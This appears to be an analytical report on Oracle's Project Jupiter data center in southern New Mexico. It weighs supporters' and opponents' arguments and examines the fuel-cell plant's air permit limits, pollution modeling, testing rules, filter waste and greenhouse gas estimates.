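Supporters also cite the switch as a reason to trust Oracle. Robin acknowledged that residents ask how they can believe a company whose story has changed, and answered that the change shows Oracle is listening. State Representative Nathan Small, who backs the project, credited the people who spoke up, including opponents, with forcing the new power plan. Opponents agree that pressure worked and conclude that they should keep applying it.

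Bloom's Aman Joshi made the broadest claim in Oracle's April announcement, calling the project "a model that can be replicated across America". Factory-built units that need only a gas supply would let a developer build without waiting for a utility. BorderPlex's argument focuses on the region, and its chairman, Lanham Napier, wants Doña Ana County to become a "Tier 1 industrial engine" for the state.

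Governor Michelle Lujan Grisham made a similar economic case for the campus in February 2025, long before the fuel-cell plan. State Representative Sarah Silva also supports the project and was cautiously optimistic about the switch to fuel cells. State Engineer Elizabeth Anderson, who regulates groundwater, defended the campus's water use, saying it would rely on an existing water right and take no water from farmers, Michigan Public (2026) reported. Oracle expects union members to fill many of the construction jobs.

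The National Hispanic Energy Council, a Florida-based advocacy group, sent the state its *Public Comment in Support of Air Quality Permit Applications for Project Jupiter* (2026). It argued that Hispanic communities in southern New Mexico have not shared fairly in large investments, and that training and long-term jobs would let families stay in the area. The letter does not mention fuel cells, so it is better evidence of support for the data center than for powering it with fuel cells.

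The number of supportive comments from individuals is a poor measure of support for the project, because some people say their names were used without permission. KSFR's *New Mexico residents say their names used without permission* (2026) reports that canvassers for the project approached residents in at least three cities, and that some letters of support later appeared on the state's comment portal under the names of people who said they had not given permission. In the City of Albuquerque's *City Councilor Tammy Fiebelkorn Statement on Falsely Attributed Comments* (2026), Fiebelkorn said someone had filed a supportive comment in her name, although she opposes the project. Neither source shows who submitted the false comments.

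### The opponents' case

In Oil & Gas Watch's *Massive New Mexico data center tries to greenwash environmental impact*, Colin Cox of the Center for Biological Diversity called the fuel cells an improvement but still a climate disaster. Like most critics, Cox used the application's original figure of about 10 million tons of greenhouse gases a year, more than the combined emissions of Albuquerque, Las Cruces and Santa Fe. The draft permit lowered that figure to 8.8 million, and the October proposal would lower it to 5.7 million, so comparisons based on the original figure now overstate the plant's expected emissions. Even at 5.7 million tons, the plant would be a very large source of greenhouse gases.

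Opponents also fear that the plant would commit New Mexico to gas for decades. In *Project Jupiter in New Mexico*, an article for the environmental group Earthworks, Sackett (2026) objected that the plant needs a new pipeline when the state should be investing in wind and solar. Cox pointed to what he called a loophole in state law that exempts private microgrids from the renewable-energy requirements on utilities. Oracle responds that the cells can run on other fuels, though nobody can guarantee a supply of them.

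The fuel cells are a fairly weak form of lock-in, since crews would replace the power modules about every five years and Oracle could choose not to renew them. The pipeline would be a stronger one if the data center thrives, because its owner would need many years of gas sales to recover the cost. In Food & Water Watch's *Environmental Orgs File Protest Against Green Chile Pipeline in Southern New Mexico*, opponents also raised the opposite danger, that the pipeline could end up stranded if the data center fails, because it would have a single customer with an uncertain future.

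Opponents also object to the plan's effects on nearby residents. Maldonado, director of the Empowerment Congress, a local group, told state legislators in the presentation *Project Jupiter* that Sunland Park, Santa Teresa and Anapra have about 21,000 residents, mostly Latino and working-class, who already face water insecurity. Kacey Hovden, an attorney at the New Mexico Environmental Law Center, told Oil & Gas Watch that ozone in the area exceeds federal standards and that the project would compound existing harm. Food & Water Watch's *Project Jupiter Data Center Unmasks Big Tech’s Playbook* (2026) describes the campus as part of a longer history of uranium mining, atomic testing and oil drilling that made New Mexico a "national sacrifice zone". Opponents conclude that the region should not have to accept more pollution to get investment. The National Hispanic Energy Council cites much the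 same history of unequal treatment but concludes that the region needs the investment.

Finally, critics say the technology is untried at this scale. Wallack wrote that the plant would be 1,000 times larger than any existing Bloom installation. That multiple is too high, because Bloom built a plant of about 27 MW in Delaware in the early 2010s, and the Jupiter plant would be less than 100 times that size. Wallack made a narrower, sounder point about the emission rates, which the applicant took from three four-hour tests of a 65 kW unit. The full plant would have about 37,000 times that unit's capacity.

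Oracle's *How fuel cells work* (2026) replies that hospitals, colleges and data centers have relied on Bloom's cells for nearly two decades. This is a reasonable answer on emissions, since a large plant made of identical units should pollute roughly in proportion to their number. It is much less convincing on the reliability of an off-grid plant with a single gas supply.

### Which baseline is right?

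Nearly every percentage in Oracle's case compares the fuel cells with the turbine plan. The comparison is consistent because it sets one permit application against another, and it would be the right one if the state were really choosing between turbines and fuel cells. But Acoma never obtained its permits and withdrew the applications. In March, Pitcock defended the turbines by saying that actual emissions would be well below the permitted levels. Four months later, Oracle used those permitted levels to show how much cleaner the fuel cells are.

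In her report to the state, Elaine Cimino, who directs the group Common Ground Rising, objected to judging the plant by comparison with another fossil-fuel technology. In her view, the question is whether the plant would add significantly to the region's burdens. Stracener, another commenter, asked the state to decide whether the facility could operate without harming health and air quality, whatever it replaced. Regulators ask a similar question in an ordinary air permit review, when they check a plant against emission rules and air-quality standards. They do not normally ask whether it improves on an abandoned plan or whether a solar plant would be better.

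The importance of methane leakage also depends on what the fuel cells are compared with. Tumblety's *Public Comment Opposing Approval or Requesting Full Evidentiary Review* warned that methane leaking from wells and pipelines could erase much of the fuel cells' claimed climate advantage. Leakage could not erase their advantage over simple-cycle turbines, because the turbines would use more gas for the same electricity and so cause more leakage. Sackett wrote more precisely that the upstream harm is as bad as a gas plant's *per unit of fuel*. Leakage matters most in a comparison with solar or wind power, which uses no gas.

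Wallack proposed another comparison, with the region's utilities. He put El Paso Electric's carbon dioxide emissions at 3.1 million tons in 2025 and those of PNM, the state's largest electric utility, at 5.3 million in 2022. The draft permit would allow the campus to emit slightly more than the two combined, while the October cap would lower the limit to less than their combined total but more than either one's emissions. Even this comparison is uneven, because it sets the most a new plant could emit against what the utilities actually emitted.

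### Solar, storage and other alternatives

Mariel Nanasi, who directs the Santa Fe group New Energy Economy, wants New Mexico to require data centers to run on 100% renewable power with storage. She told Oil & Gas Watch that, given the state's sun and wind, there is no excuse for using a slightly cleaner fossil fuel, and that renewables protect a buyer from swings in fuel prices. At an output of 1,600 MW, every $1 per million Btu increase in the price of gas would cost the plant about $90 million a year.

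Michael Egbert, an Oracle spokesman, replied that the campus needs "highly reliable, around-the-clock power" and that Bloom's cells meet this need better than solar. Solar would also need far more land than the campus covers. Panels that follow the sun in southern New Mexico produce about 30% of their rated output, averaged over the year. By a rough calculation, supplying 1,600 MW from them alone would take about 5,300 MW of panels, or nearly 6,000 MW allowing for battery losses. At five to seven acres per megawatt, they would cover roughly 45 to 65 square miles. Food & Water Watch puts the campus at 1,400 acres, or about two square miles.

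The batteries would have to power the campus through a 14-hour winter night, which would take about 22,000 MWh of storage. A run of cloudy days would require more storage, more panels or another source of power. Wind would help because it often blows at night, but it can also drop for days. An all-renewable supply looks physically possible, but it would be an enormous project and very unlikely to be ready as soon as the developers want power.

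In KRWG's *Environmental groups file protest against pipeline to power Project Jupiter* (2026), the environmental attorney David Baake said opponents would probably count it as a victory if the developers proposed almost all solar, with a very small gas plant as backup and perhaps a smaller pipeline. Such a plant might use little gas over a year, but to keep the whole campus running through several days with little sun, it would need nearly full capacity and a pipeline large enough to supply it. The plant could be small only if the operator bought far more batteries or cut back its computing in bad weather.

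A less ambitious mix would keep the fuel cells and add about 1,600 MW of solar panels on 12 to 18 square miles. The cells could then run at lower output during the day, and the plant would use roughly 30% less gas. Oracle once suggested it might take this approach. In March, Pitcock promised to integrate carbon-free energy, "such as solar and/or fuel cells", into the campus microgrid by 2045. *Oracle's renewable energy plan raises questions over Project Jupiter emissions, local benefits* (Willis, 2026) reports that the 2 GW of generation Oracle sought in September may never supply the campus directly, and that county commissioners have questioned whether it would cut emissions at the site or benefit the county. BorderPlex is still pursuing solar, storage and geothermal power, but separately from Project Jupiter.

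### Stopping the project or changing it

Food & Water Watch wants to stop the data center however it is powered. The group supports a national moratorium on data center construction and called for one in New Mexico in its *New Report, Photos Make Urgent Case for Data Center Moratorium* (2026). Socorro and Santa Fe counties adopted their own moratoriums during the summer.

Other opponents focus on the permit and leave open alternatives to denying it. Cimino asked the state to deny it or require much more environmental review. In its petition, Earthworks urges regulators to reject it until the developers meet certain safeguards. Tumblety wanted it denied or, failing that, a count of emissions along the whole gas supply chain, independent checks of the company's claims, and binding reports of actual energy and water use. Wallack asked why the exhaust stacks have no catalysts to remove NOx and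 carbon monoxide, which he said could cut those pollutants by more than 90%.

The state could attach reporting rules or exhaust controls to the plant as designed. Nanasi demands that all data centers run entirely on renewable power, which would require a different plant for Project Jupiter and so amounts to rejecting the plan. State Senator Jeff Steinborn has proposed a slower change, a law that would require microgrids to be carbon-free by 2045.

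Some officials have criticized the project without asking the state to stop it. County Commissioner Susie Kimble questioned Oracle's transparency. US Representative Melanie Stansbury asked for a clear public accounting of the water (Rep. Stansbury's office, 2026). *New Mexico state senators voice Project Jupiter concerns* (Johnson, 2026) reported that four state senators aired concerns on July 2 and announced a public listening session. News From The States reported that Hovden similarly told the judge in the Environmental Law Center's suit against the county that the case was about whether the county had followed the law, not whether the project would do good or harm.

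### What opinion polls show

The available polls are about data centers in general. The University of Virginia's *Data Center Opinion Project* surveyed more than 3,200 American adults and found that 65% opposed a data center in their local area. If the sample mirrored the population, only about 20 respondents lived in New Mexico.

In neighboring Texas, a University of Texas survey of 1,200 self-reported registered voters found that a majority opposed data centers in their community, including nearly two-thirds of rural Texans (Insurance Journal, *New Poll Shows Majority of Texans Oppose Data Center Construction*, 2026). In Colorado, which also borders New Mexico, 82% of 1,389 voters surveyed opposed a data center in their city or town (Flaherty, *Colorado 2026 AI & Data Center Opinion Survey*, 2026).

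Surveys of this size have a random sampling error of about three percentage points or less, so chance does not explain the majorities. They make it likely that a new data center would start out unpopular in southern New Mexico too. But respondents were considering a hypothetical data center, not this one's jobs, payments or fuel cells, and views in Doña Ana County could differ in either direction. The 7,000 comments on the turbine plan are not a reliable measure of local opinion, because the people who wrote them chose to take part.

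### The facts in dispute

Oracle bases its air quality argument on the low emission rates of Bloom's equipment. Opponents doubt that short tests of one unit can predict the emissions of a whole plant as it ages, and say that even a modest increase in pollution matters where the air already fails the ozone standard. Oracle also says the fuel cells produce no toxic chemicals, while Cimino and Wallack point to past penalties against Bloom over hazardous waste.

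How much the plant contributes to climate change depends on how much gas it uses in practice and how much methane escapes before the gas reaches it. It is also unclear whether the purchases Oracle makes to meet its promise of carbon-free matching would lead to clean generation that nobody would otherwise have built.

Oracle says the fuel cells and the closed-loop cooling system need little water once filled. Tumblety replied that "closed-loop" does not mean "water-free", and asked for figures on leaks, maintenance and demand during heat waves. The parties also disagree about whether using an existing water right harms other users.

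Oracle's promise to pay for its own power covers the direct cost. Nanasi wants proof that no costs will reach other customers' bills by any route, which would include the substation and any later sale of surplus power.

In April, Oracle said construction was on schedule. In November, Gentin reported that the developers had asked for the first time to delay the permit process. Cox argues that the state has cast aside "critical due process protections" for the project, according to News From The States' *NM residents protest pending Project Jupiter air quality permit outside Environment Department* (2026). If a court agreed, the permit could come too late to help the developers or be overturned after it was issued.

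## Air pollution and waste near the site

The draft permit's yearly limits are the first test of Oracle's promise to protect local air. They are lower than the turbine plan's limits for every pollutant, but the size of the reduction varies widely.

### The yearly limits and the 92% cut

The New Mexico Environment Department's July draft would allow the plant to emit 37.2 tons of NOx a year, 161.2 tons of carbon monoxide, 124.0 tons of volatile organic compounds and 75.4 tons of fine particles. Carbon monoxide reduces the blood's ability to carry oxygen. Volatile organic compounds are carbon-based gases, many of which react with NOx in sunlight to form ozone. Fine particles, or PM2.5, are at most 2.5 micrometers across and can travel deep into the lungs.

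Oracle's 92% compares the NOx limit with the 490 tons that Acoma requested for its two turbine plants together. Acoma's slightly higher first projections, which the Albuquerque Journal reported, would give 92.5%. The same calculation for the other pollutants gives:

| Pollutant (tons a year) | Turbines | Fuel cells | Cut | Cut per MW of capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nitrogen oxides | 490.0 | 37.2 | 92% | 91% |
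| Carbon monoxide | 490.0 | 161.2 | 67% | 62% |
| Volatile organic compounds | 203.8 | 124.0 | 39% | 30% |
| Fine particles (PM2.5) | 434.4 | 75.4 | 83% | 80% |
| Sulfur dioxide | 201.1 | 0.08 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| Ammonia | 947.5 | none listed | about 100% | about 100% |

The last column adjusts for the turbines' larger combined capacity, 2.83 GW compared with 2.46 GW for the fuel cells. The adjustment matters most for volatile organic compounds, where the fuel cells' advantage was already smallest.

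Sulfur dioxide emissions would nearly disappear because the plant would remove sulfur from the gas before it reaches the cells. Ammonia emissions would disappear because the turbines' ammonia comes from catalytic NOx treatment, which the fuel cells would not have. This would also reduce fine particles, since ammonia reacts with other pollutants in the air to form them.

The turbine figures are based on caps that Acoma had accepted, which were well below what its equipment could emit, rather than on the usual worst case. In its December 2025 letter, the New Mexico Environment Department put the East plant's potential emissions without caps at up to 521 tons of NOx, 476 tons of carbon monoxide and 311 tons of particles a year. A comparison with those figures would have favored the fuel cells even more. The output cap proposed in October would lower the fuel cells' limits by about a third, to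 roughly 24 tons of NOx and 105 tons of carbon monoxide.

The department also lists 1.4 tons a year of hazardous air pollutants, which federal law treats separately because they can cause cancer or other serious harm. The draft permit includes this total for information and sets no separate limit for it. The permit's entry for xylenes, 0.7 tons, is too large to fit the total. The New Mexico Environment Department's *10883 Yucca Growth Infrastructure-YGI Microgrid Modeling Review Report* (2026) gives 0.066 tons of xylenes, 1.15 tons of methanol and 0.20 tons of benzene, which add up to about 1.4. The plant would be far below the thresholds for a major source of hazardous air pollutants, which are 10 tons a year of any one pollutant or 25 tons in all.

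The project would still be a major source under Title V, a federal program with a general threshold of 100 tons a year, because of its carbon monoxide and volatile organic compound emissions. Title V requires an operating permit that collects all of a plant's air rules in one document. It does not trigger the stricter federal review that starts at 250 tons a year.

### Where the emission rates come from

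For testing purposes, the New Mexico Environment Department lists expected rates of 0.003 pounds of NOx per megawatt-hour, 0.013 pounds of carbon monoxide, 0.010 pounds of volatile organic compounds and 0.00608 pounds of fine particles. The yearly limits for all four are 15% higher than what the plant would emit at these rates if it ran at maximum output. The department removed the same 15% margin from the greenhouse gas estimate but kept it in these limits.

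The NOx and carbon monoxide rates match the ones Bloom publishes. Bloom says its equipment emits no particles and publishes no rate for them, so Yucca Growth Infrastructure used existing test results, which it considers a cautious choice. Bloom attributes the particles in those tests to a sampling method that can read too high and to dust in the intake air. If Bloom is right, the permit overstates the particles the plant would add to the air. But Yucca's choice is safer for neighbors because the limit doesn't depend on Bloom's explanation being correct.

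The three four-hour tests that Wallack criticized can show what a unit in good condition emits, but very little about how emissions change over five years or how much they vary across thousands of units.

The New Mexico Environment Department's *Administrative Record Index* (2026) lists an eight-page review of fuel-cell microgrid applications and recent emissions tests, which the outside contractor ERG sent on May 28. The limits in the July draft are the same as in Yucca's April application, so the department had not changed the rates by then in response to the review or its own questions.

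### How the state checked the effect on local air

Air-quality standards limit the concentration of a pollutant in the air people breathe, in micrograms per cubic meter (µg/m³). Regulators use a dispersion model to estimate that concentration from a plant's emissions, which are measured in tons a year. Trinity Consultants, working for the applicant, used AERMOD, the standard American model, and the department's modeler reviewed the results.

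For each hour of weather data, AERMOD calculates how high the warm exhaust from each stack rises and how widely wind and turbulence spread it. In simplified form, the average concentration in the plume is the emission rate divided by the wind speed and by the plume's cross-section. The program then adds the contributions of all 2,275 stacks at each point on a grid. The points were 50 meters apart along the plant's fence and up to two kilometers apart farther out. The modelers used five years of weather data from Sunland Park, covering 2018–2022. They included 425 equipment housings because the turbulent air behind a building can pull exhaust toward the ground.

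The results then go through two stages. In the first, the review of a pollutant ends if the plant's own contribution is below a "significant impact level", a small fraction of the standard. Carbon monoxide, sulfur dioxide and nitrogen dioxide all passed at this stage. Nitrogen dioxide, the form of NOx that the standards cover, came closest to its level, with an hourly peak of 5.7 µg/m³ against 7.52 µg/m³. That peak was about nine miles east-northeast of the plant, on higher ground that the plume could reach.

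Particles needed the second stage, in which the modelers added pollution from other sources nearby and a background level from the monitor at Desert View Elementary School in Sunland Park. The New Mexico Environment Department reported these maximums, all at or near the plant's western fence:

| Standard | Plant alone (µg/m³) | Total (µg/m³) | Limit (µg/m³) | Total as share of limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
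| PM2.5, 24 hours | 3.2 | 27.5 | 35 | 79% |
| PM2.5, annual | 0.75 | 8.2 | 12 | 68% |
| PM10, 24 hours | 4.9 | 78.1 | 150 | 52% |

PM10 includes coarser particles, up to 10 micrometers across. Existing pollution accounts for most of the total in every row. The plant would raise the annual PM2.5 level at its fence by about a tenth of the background, and by less farther away. The department concluded that the plant would not cause or contribute to a breach of any air-quality standard and that the modeling supported issuing the permit.

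That conclusion is less secure because the department compared annual PM2.5 with a limit of 12 µg/m³, which the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) lowered to 9 µg/m³ in 2024. In 2025, the EPA asked a court to reverse the change. The plant would still pass under the lower limit, but the total would be 91% of that limit.

The exhaust figures also look wrong, because they imply more heat than the fuel could supply. The modelers assumed that each stack is 8.2 feet across and releases exhaust at 16.4 feet per second and 350 °F. By a rough calculation, 2,275 such stacks would carry away about 6,000 MW of heat. All the gas allowed by the draft permit would supply only about 4,700 MW, and around half of that would become electricity. In the model, a plume with too much heat rises too high and spreads out more before it reaches the ground. Correcting the figures would therefore tend to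 raise the estimated concentrations, by an amount that depends on the wind and the wakes of the housings.

### The October emails

The modeling changed after the draft permit. Searchlight New Mexico's *Environment Department emails raise questions about Project Jupiter emissions* (2026) reported on October 15 that staff had noted that some estimated concentrations had doubled in recent modeling.

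In a dispersion model, concentrations are proportional to emissions. If the emission rates stayed the same, a doubling of concentrations must have come from other inputs, such as the exhaust flow, the height and layout of the stacks, or nearby buildings. It would not mean that the fuel cells are dirtier than Bloom claims.

Doubling the plant's June contribution to daily PM2.5 would bring the total to 30.7 µg/m³, or 88% of the limit. The same doubling would bring PM10 to 55% of its limit and nitrogen dioxide above its significance level. Exceeding that level would require the fuller second-stage analysis but would not in itself breach a standard. Carbon monoxide and sulfur dioxide would remain negligible.

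Annual PM2.5 comes closest to its limit. Doubling the plant's contribution would bring the total at the fence to 8.95 µg/m³. That is 75% of the old limit of 12 µg/m³ but more than 99% of the newer limit of 9 µg/m³, so the choice of limit, a side issue in June, could determine whether the plant passes by a wide or narrow margin.

The day after Searchlight's report, Oracle announced the cap on the plant's output, citing technical questions from the department's Air Quality Bureau and public comments. If the plant's contribution were double the June estimate and the cap cut emissions by 35%, the contribution would fall to 1.3 times that estimate. Annual PM2.5 at the fence would then be about 8.4 µg/m³, or 94% of the newer limit. A yearly cap would help less with meeting the daily standard, because the plant could still run at full power on days when the air is already bad.

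### Ozone

The plant would stand just outside an area that already fails the federal ozone standard of 70 parts per billion, averaged over eight hours. The EPA designated Sunland Park a "nonattainment area" in 2018. The New Mexico Environment Department's modeling review puts the area about six miles from the plant, but the boundary coordinates in its statement of basis put the western edge about four miles away.

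The plant could face stricter rules if it were a few miles away, inside the nonattainment area. A new plant there is a major source if it emits 100 tons a year of NOx or volatile organic compounds, or less where the ozone problem is more serious. Its owner must install the most effective controls available and pay for reductions elsewhere to offset its emissions. The July draft put the plant's emissions of volatile organic compounds at 124 tons a year, which would make it a major source there. The October cap would lower that to about 81 tons.

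Air pollution crosses the state line. *Federal Clean Air Act El Paso County §179B Demonstration*, which the consulting firm Ramboll prepared for Texas regulators, discusses a shared "Paso Del Norte Airshed" and a nonattainment area that includes parts of both states. Regulators call that area "El Paso-Las Cruces", but its New Mexico part is only the Sunland Park corner of Doña Ana County, well south of Las Cruces. Section 179B of the Clean Air Act allows a state to argue that it would meet an air quality standard if not for pollution from another country. For El Paso, that country is Mexico, where Juárez lies just across the border.

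Stacks emit almost no ozone directly. It forms downwind from NOx and volatile organic compounds, and a full simulation of that chemistry takes much more work than a dispersion model. For smaller plants, regulators therefore use a shortcut. The EPA simulated hypothetical plants in many counties and recorded how much ozone each one added. For the one in Otero County, New Mexico, 500 tons of NOx raised ozone by 1.21 ppb, so about 413.5 tons would raise it by 1 ppb. The corresponding figure for volatile organic compounds is 82,121 tons. Yucca Growth Infrastructure applied both to its own emissions:

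37.2 ÷ 413.5 + 124.0 ÷ 82,121 = 0.0915 ppb

This is about 0.18 µg/m³, less than a tenth of the 1 ppb, or 1.96 µg/m³, that regulators treat as significant.

The department's modeling review gives a much higher figure, 1.546 µg/m³, probably because it used different inputs. Acoma, LLC's *Ozone MERPs*, part of the earlier turbine application, includes a stricter general formula from the state that divides NOx by 340 and volatile organic compounds by 4,679. Entering 250 tons of each pollutant, the most a plant could emit without becoming a major source under the stricter review, gives 1.546. The higher figure therefore appears to be the maximum for any plant below that threshold, and 0.18 an estimate for this plant.

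The Otero County figures may not suit the site well. They give almost no weight to volatile organic compounds, as is typical where the air has little NOx. These compounds can form more ozone near a large city, where NOx is plentiful, and the fuel cells would emit more than three times as much of them as NOx. But the estimate is small with either set of figures, since even the state's stricter formula gives only about 0.27 µg/m³ for the plant's own emissions.

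The switch from turbines to fuel cells meaningfully reduced the project's estimated effect on ozone. The turbines would have come much closer to the significance level. Acoma used the Otero County figures to estimate up to 1.19 µg/m³ for the West plant alone. Adding both turbine plants at their January limits gives about 2.3 µg/m³, which is above the significance level, though neither plant reached it separately.

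On June 28 Ramboll sent the state a memorandum estimating the ozone impacts of a proposed microgrid in southern Doña Ana County, according to the New Mexico Environment Department index. In its statement of basis, completed a month later, the department relied on the screening figure of 0.18 µg/m³ and concluded that the project would not contribute to a breach of the ozone standard. The regulators' test allows small increases, and the plant passes it easily. Opponents who reject any increase in an area with unhealthy air are applying a stricter test.

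### How the state would check emissions

The fuel-cell plant would have no pollution-control equipment. Its emissions would stay low only if the cells worked as designed, so the state would need to detect when they didn't.

The turbines would have had catalysts to remove NOx, carbon monoxide and volatile organic compounds. The New Mexico Environment Department's *Legal Notice and Preliminary Determination for an Air Quality Permit* for the East plant also lists instruments on every turbine to measure NOx and carbon monoxide continuously. The department listed the same instruments for the West plant. Fitting these instruments to 2,275 small stacks would be far more expensive, and the draft permit does not require it.

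The catalysts Wallack proposed for the fuel cells would be more useful against carbon monoxide, the plant's largest listed pollutant apart from greenhouse gases, than against NOx. The usual NOx catalyst would also bring back ammonia emissions.

The draft permit relies on the pressure and temperature sensors in every unit instead of continuous emissions monitors. The operator would have to record the sensor readings at least once an hour. The readings can show that a unit is leaking gas or running abnormally, but the sensors do not measure any pollutant. The operator would propose acceptable ranges for the readings in a monitoring plan within 90 days of receiving the permit, and would follow the proposed plan while waiting for the department to approve it.

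Only stack tests would directly measure NOx, carbon monoxide, volatile organic compounds and particles. Each quarter, the operator would test 1% of the clusters entering service, or at least six if fewer than 600 qualify. It would then test 1% each year. Good early results would reduce the yearly tests to two clusters from each year's group.

A small sample can easily miss rare faults. Suppose 23 of the 2,275 clusters, about 1%, had unusually high emissions. A random test of 23 clusters would include at least one of them about 21% of the time, and a test of two only about 2% of the time. Testing the least efficient clusters first should improve those odds. Rare faults would matter little to neighbors, because if 1% of the clusters emitted ten times the expected amount, the plant's total emissions would rise by only 9%. The greater danger is a gradual increase in emissions from all the clusters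 as they age, which even a few tests should reveal.

The draft permit has a weakness here. Once the operator has moved to the smaller sample, full testing resumes only if a result exceeds ten times the expected rate:

| Pollutant | Expected rate (lb per MWh) | Rate that restores full testing (lb per MWh) | Yearly total at the higher rate (tons) | Yearly limit (tons) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nitrogen oxides | 0.003 | 0.03 | 323 | 37.2 |
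| Carbon monoxide | 0.013 | 0.13 | 1,402 | 161.2 |
| Volatile organic compounds | 0.010 | 0.10 | 1,078 | 124.0 |
| Fine particles | 0.00608 | 0.0608 | 656 | 75.4 |

The yearly totals assume that the whole plant runs at full output. At 1,600 MW, the NOx total would be about 210 tons.

The tenfold figure is a trigger for more testing and does not allow the plant to emit that much, since the yearly limits would still apply. To check compliance each month, the operator would have to apply the highest result from the most recent stack tests to the output of the entire plant. At full output, a NOx result of about 0.00345 pounds per megawatt-hour, 15% above the expected rate, would bring the calculated yearly total to the limit.

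A test result three times the expected rate could therefore show a violation and still leave the operator free to test only two clusters a year from each group. The draft permit would be more consistent if full testing resumed whenever a result implied a breach of the yearly limit. Carbon monoxide is the clearest example, because at full output a rate only 1.8 times the expected one would take the plant past 250 tons, the threshold for the stricter federal review.

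The trigger for restoring full testing is probably high because of measurement limits. At the expected rate, the exhaust would contain less than a tenth of a part per million of NOx, which ordinary stack-test instruments may not measure reliably. A result must also exceed the test method's detection limit before it can restore full testing. A test too coarse to detect NOx at the expected rate would also leave Oracle's claim unverified, because it could not confirm that rate.

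The New Mexico Environment Department was stricter about the gas that escapes when crews start up or service the sulfur-removal units. Yucca asked for an exemption, estimating that this work would emit less than half a ton of any regulated pollutant a year. The department refused, explaining in its statement of basis that nothing limited how often crews would need to purge the vessels. It set a limit of 0.34 tons of volatile organic compounds a year and drafted two ways to check compliance.

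One option appears to contain an error. The operator would have to count 780,900 cubic feet of vented gas for each unit it starts, but Yucca calculated that volume for all 95 units together. Taken literally, the rule means that starting a single unit would use nearly the whole yearly allowance. The other option avoids the problem by limiting the number of purges instead, to 570 a year for startups and 380 a year for shutdowns and maintenance.

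### The used sulfur filters

The sulfur-removal material would become the plant's main recurring chemical waste. If each vessel holds the 1,370 cubic feet stated in the application, replacing the contents of one vessel in each of the 95 units every two years would produce about 65,000 cubic feet of used material a year, enough to fill 27 forty-foot shipping containers. The true amount may be smaller because the application gives the volume in standard cubic feet, which measure gas at a set pressure, and the same gas at a higher pressure would fit in a smaller vessel.

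In June, Oracle wrote that fuel cells "do not generate, store, or contain toxic chemicals as part of their ...". It said the filters only remove the sulfur-based odorant that gas companies add so that people can smell a leak. Oracle also promised lawful disposal of the used material.

The permit documents contradict the broad version of this claim, that the plant is free of toxic chemicals, since they list benzene, methanol and xylenes in the exhaust. The plant emits a small quantity of hazardous air pollutants, 1.4 tons a year. Some or all of these substances may come from the gas supply, but the plant still emits them.

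Oracle's account of the filters is also incomplete. Natural gas can contain traces of benzene, which causes cancer, and filter material that captures sulfur compounds can also collect benzene. Under federal rules, used filter material counts as hazardous waste if the liquid from a standard leaching test contains at least 0.5 milligrams of benzene per liter. The result depends on the gas, the type of filter material and how long it stays in use.

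The EPA previously accused Bloom of failing to manage used filters containing benzene as hazardous waste, and Bloom settled in 2020 for a little over $1 million. Cimino and Wallack cite Bloom's record on hazardous waste as a reason to distrust the assurances about Project Jupiter. Oracle's June answer mentioned neither benzene nor the earlier case. The settlement shows that a promise to follow the law does not resolve the harder question of how the law classifies the waste. It does not show that Bloom would mishandle the waste in New Mexico, and the company now knows how federal regulators view it.

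The state has not settled that classification either. Its permit reviewers wrote that crews must isolate and purge the system before changing the filters, to keep hydrocarbons and sulfur gases out of the air. They also wrote that crews must meet hazardous-waste requirements, "if any". The yearly sampling in the draft permit would measure sulfur in the cleaned gas, not benzene in the used filters. Residents would learn much more about the waste from leaching tests on used material from another Bloom site with similar gas, and the developers could publish the results before the plant opens.

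## Greenhouse gas emissions

Between November 2025 and October 2026, estimates of the project's greenhouse gas emissions fell from about 14 million tons a year to 5.7 million. Cleaner technology accounts for less than half of that drop. The rest comes from lower installed capacity and a cap on output.

### Why the published totals differ

| Plan | Million short tons of CO2e a year | Million metric tons | Assumption |
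|---|---|---|---|
| Gas turbines, November 2025 | 14.0 | 12.7 | Both plants at full load |
| Fuel-cell application, April 2026 | 10.1 | 9.2 | Full load plus 15% |
| Draft permit, July 29, 2026 | 8.8 | 8.0 | Full load |
| Proposed output cap, October 2026 | 5.7 | 5.2 | About 65% of full load |

The attorney David Baake estimated the turbine figure. The news site Source NM reported that climate advocates assumed the numbers were typos because they were so high.

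Yucca Growth Infrastructure's application for the fuel cells listed greenhouse gas emissions of 10,144,115 tons, an estimate of 8,820,970 tons plus a 15% safety factor. The New Mexico Environment Department removed the 1,323,145-ton margin because it considered the estimate already large enough. Wallack took the margin as a sign that the applicant's consultants lacked confidence in their numbers. A margin leaves some useful room for error when a pollutant has a binding limit, but it has little purpose for greenhouse gases, which the draft permit lists only for reporting. Removing it changed neither the equipment nor the amount of gas the plant could use.

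The October figure reflects the cap on operating output. The cap would lower permitted emissions by 3.1 million tons but might hardly change actual emissions.

A fairer comparison uses the same output for both technologies. At 1,600 MW, turbines with the emission rate implied by Baake's estimate would emit about 7.9 million tons a year, and the fuel cells would emit 5.7 million, or 28% less. That reduction is much smaller than the 59% drop from the first total in the table to the last.

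Oracle's July letter, quoted in Fierce Network's *Oracle does damage control after New Mexico data center backlash*, claimed a 21% cut in carbon dioxide. If that cut brings emissions down to the application's 10.1 million short tons, it implies a turbine total of 12.8 million. Baake's figure is close, at 12.7 million, but it is in metric tons. If Oracle mixed the two units, it understated the reduction.

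### How large the emissions are

A state inventory put New Mexico's 2018 emissions at about 114 million metric tons, more than half from oil and gas production. Emissions under the turbine plan would have equaled 11% of that total. The draft permit's figure equals 7%, and the October figure equals just under 5%.

Albuquerque emitted 5.8 million metric tons of greenhouse gases in 2017, or about 6.4 million short tons. If emissions per person are about the same in Las Cruces, the two cities together emit roughly 7.7 million short tons. The draft permit's total is about 15% higher than that. The October total is about a quarter lower than the two cities' combined emissions, but still nearly as large as Albuquerque's alone.

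By Baake's count, the October total for the plant's emissions would offset 38% of the 13.5 million metric tons that New Mexico cut between 2005 and 2024, and the July total would offset 59%.

### Why the total triggers no federal review

In May, the New Mexico Environment Department stated in its public notice only that the fuel cells would emit more than 75,000 tons of greenhouse gases a year, the same figure it had given for the turbines. The notice omitted the actual estimate, which was more than 100 times larger.

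In 2014 the US Supreme Court ruled that greenhouse gases alone cannot make a plant a major source under Prevention of Significant Deterioration, a federal permitting program. The applicant must consider the best available controls for greenhouse gases only if the plant exceeds the threshold for another pollutant, such as carbon monoxide, and also emits more than 75,000 tons of greenhouse gases. Project Jupiter's 161 tons of carbon monoxide are below the 250-ton threshold, so its 8.8 million tons of greenhouse gases do not require that review.

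The federal carbon dioxide standard for new power plants does not apply either. The department noted that the standard covers gas turbines, which this plant would not have.

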